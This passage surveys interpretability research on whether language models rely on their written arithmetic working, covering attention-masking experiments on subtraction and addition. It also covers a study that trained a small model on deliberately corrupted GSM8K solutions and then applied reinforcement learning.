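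The experiment covers 47 four-digit subtractions with up to three borrows. Dalton split the written solutions into 2,783 short pieces, such as headings and sentences, and blocked attention to one piece at a time in every layer. The effect on the model's next prediction is the divergence

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where *P* is the normal prediction and *Q* is the prediction with the piece hidden. If the model normally gives the digit 5 a probability of 90% and some other digit 10%, and hiding a piece changes this to 45% and 55%, the divergence is 0.45. A piece's importance is the average divergence over the later piece that it affects most or over the answer, whichever is larger.

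Pieces of the working generally mattered more to the two later versions of the model than to the first. The difference between versions was smaller for statements about borrowing, such as "Borrow 1 from the tens place", than for statements about carrying in addition. Dalton concludes that a model's reliance on its written working depends on the task. The evidence about borrowing is limited, though, because only 10 of the 2,783 pieces apply a borrow from an earlier column, as in "Reduce the hundreds digit by 1".

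In subtraction, the pieces with the highest importance scores were headings like "Step 3: Subtract the tens place", which contain no intermediate result. Hiding the name of the next column makes the following line hard to predict, even if the model can still do the subtraction. In the addition experiments, hiding a piece had by far its largest effect on the piece immediately after it. A high score therefore doesn't mean the final answer would change.

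To see whether answers do change, Dalton hid part of the working and let the model write new continuations. Hiding the line that uses a carry did little more damage than hiding a random line. When Dalton also hid the line before it, which usually establishes the carry, the finished model's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when two random lines were hidden. The model can evidently recover a carry as long as one of the two lines remains visible. However, the published percentages are consistent with a sample of just 28 problems. Hiding both lines also disturbed other digits, so the loss of the carry may not explain the whole drop. The experiment covered only addition, and running it on subtraction would test borrowing better than the importance scores do.

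### Training on working with wrong operands

The studies so far insert an error after training. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, instead put errors into the training solutions. They trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K solutions with six types of error they had observed in the model's own attempts.

One type is an operand error, in which the solution uses a number from the problem or the earlier working in the wrong place. For example, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, and half of those students, 6 in all, have black hair. The correct solution is 6 × 2 = 12 students with brown eyes and 12 × 3/2 = 18 in the class. In the corrupted version, the second step is 2 × 3/2 = 3, which uses the 2 from the previous calculation instead of its result, 12. The other types are wrong arithmetic, an invented number, a wrong operator,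 an added step and an omitted step.

A program inserted the error into the first or last equation and updated any later steps that depended on it. The team varied the share of corrupted solutions from 10% to 100% and whether the final answer agreed with the working, which gave 361 training sets including the clean one. After this training, each model went through reinforcement learning on the original problems. It wrote eight solutions at a time and learned from which ones reached the right answer.

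Before reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean solutions to an average of 13.8% when all solutions were corrupted, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was about 60% at every level of corruption. These averages combine all six error types, but the worst single training set finished only 1.8 points below the clean one, so operand errors lowered final accuracy by at most that much.

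The model still benefited from seeing some solutions first, as reinforcement learning alone reached only 35.0%. Eight short examples with nonsensical sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised this to 69.3%, more than the 60.7% after training on thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns how to lay out a solution from the examples and learns to reason from reinforcement learning. The results come from one small model and one collection of problems, so larger models may respond differently.

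The accuracy figures count only final answers, so the recovery also doesn't show that the working became correct. Some of the training sets pair wrong working with the right answer, which should teach a model to ignore its working, while others carry the error into the answer, which should teach it to do the same. Replacing 35 with 38 in the trained models' working would show whether they learned these different behaviors and whether reinforcement learning removed them.
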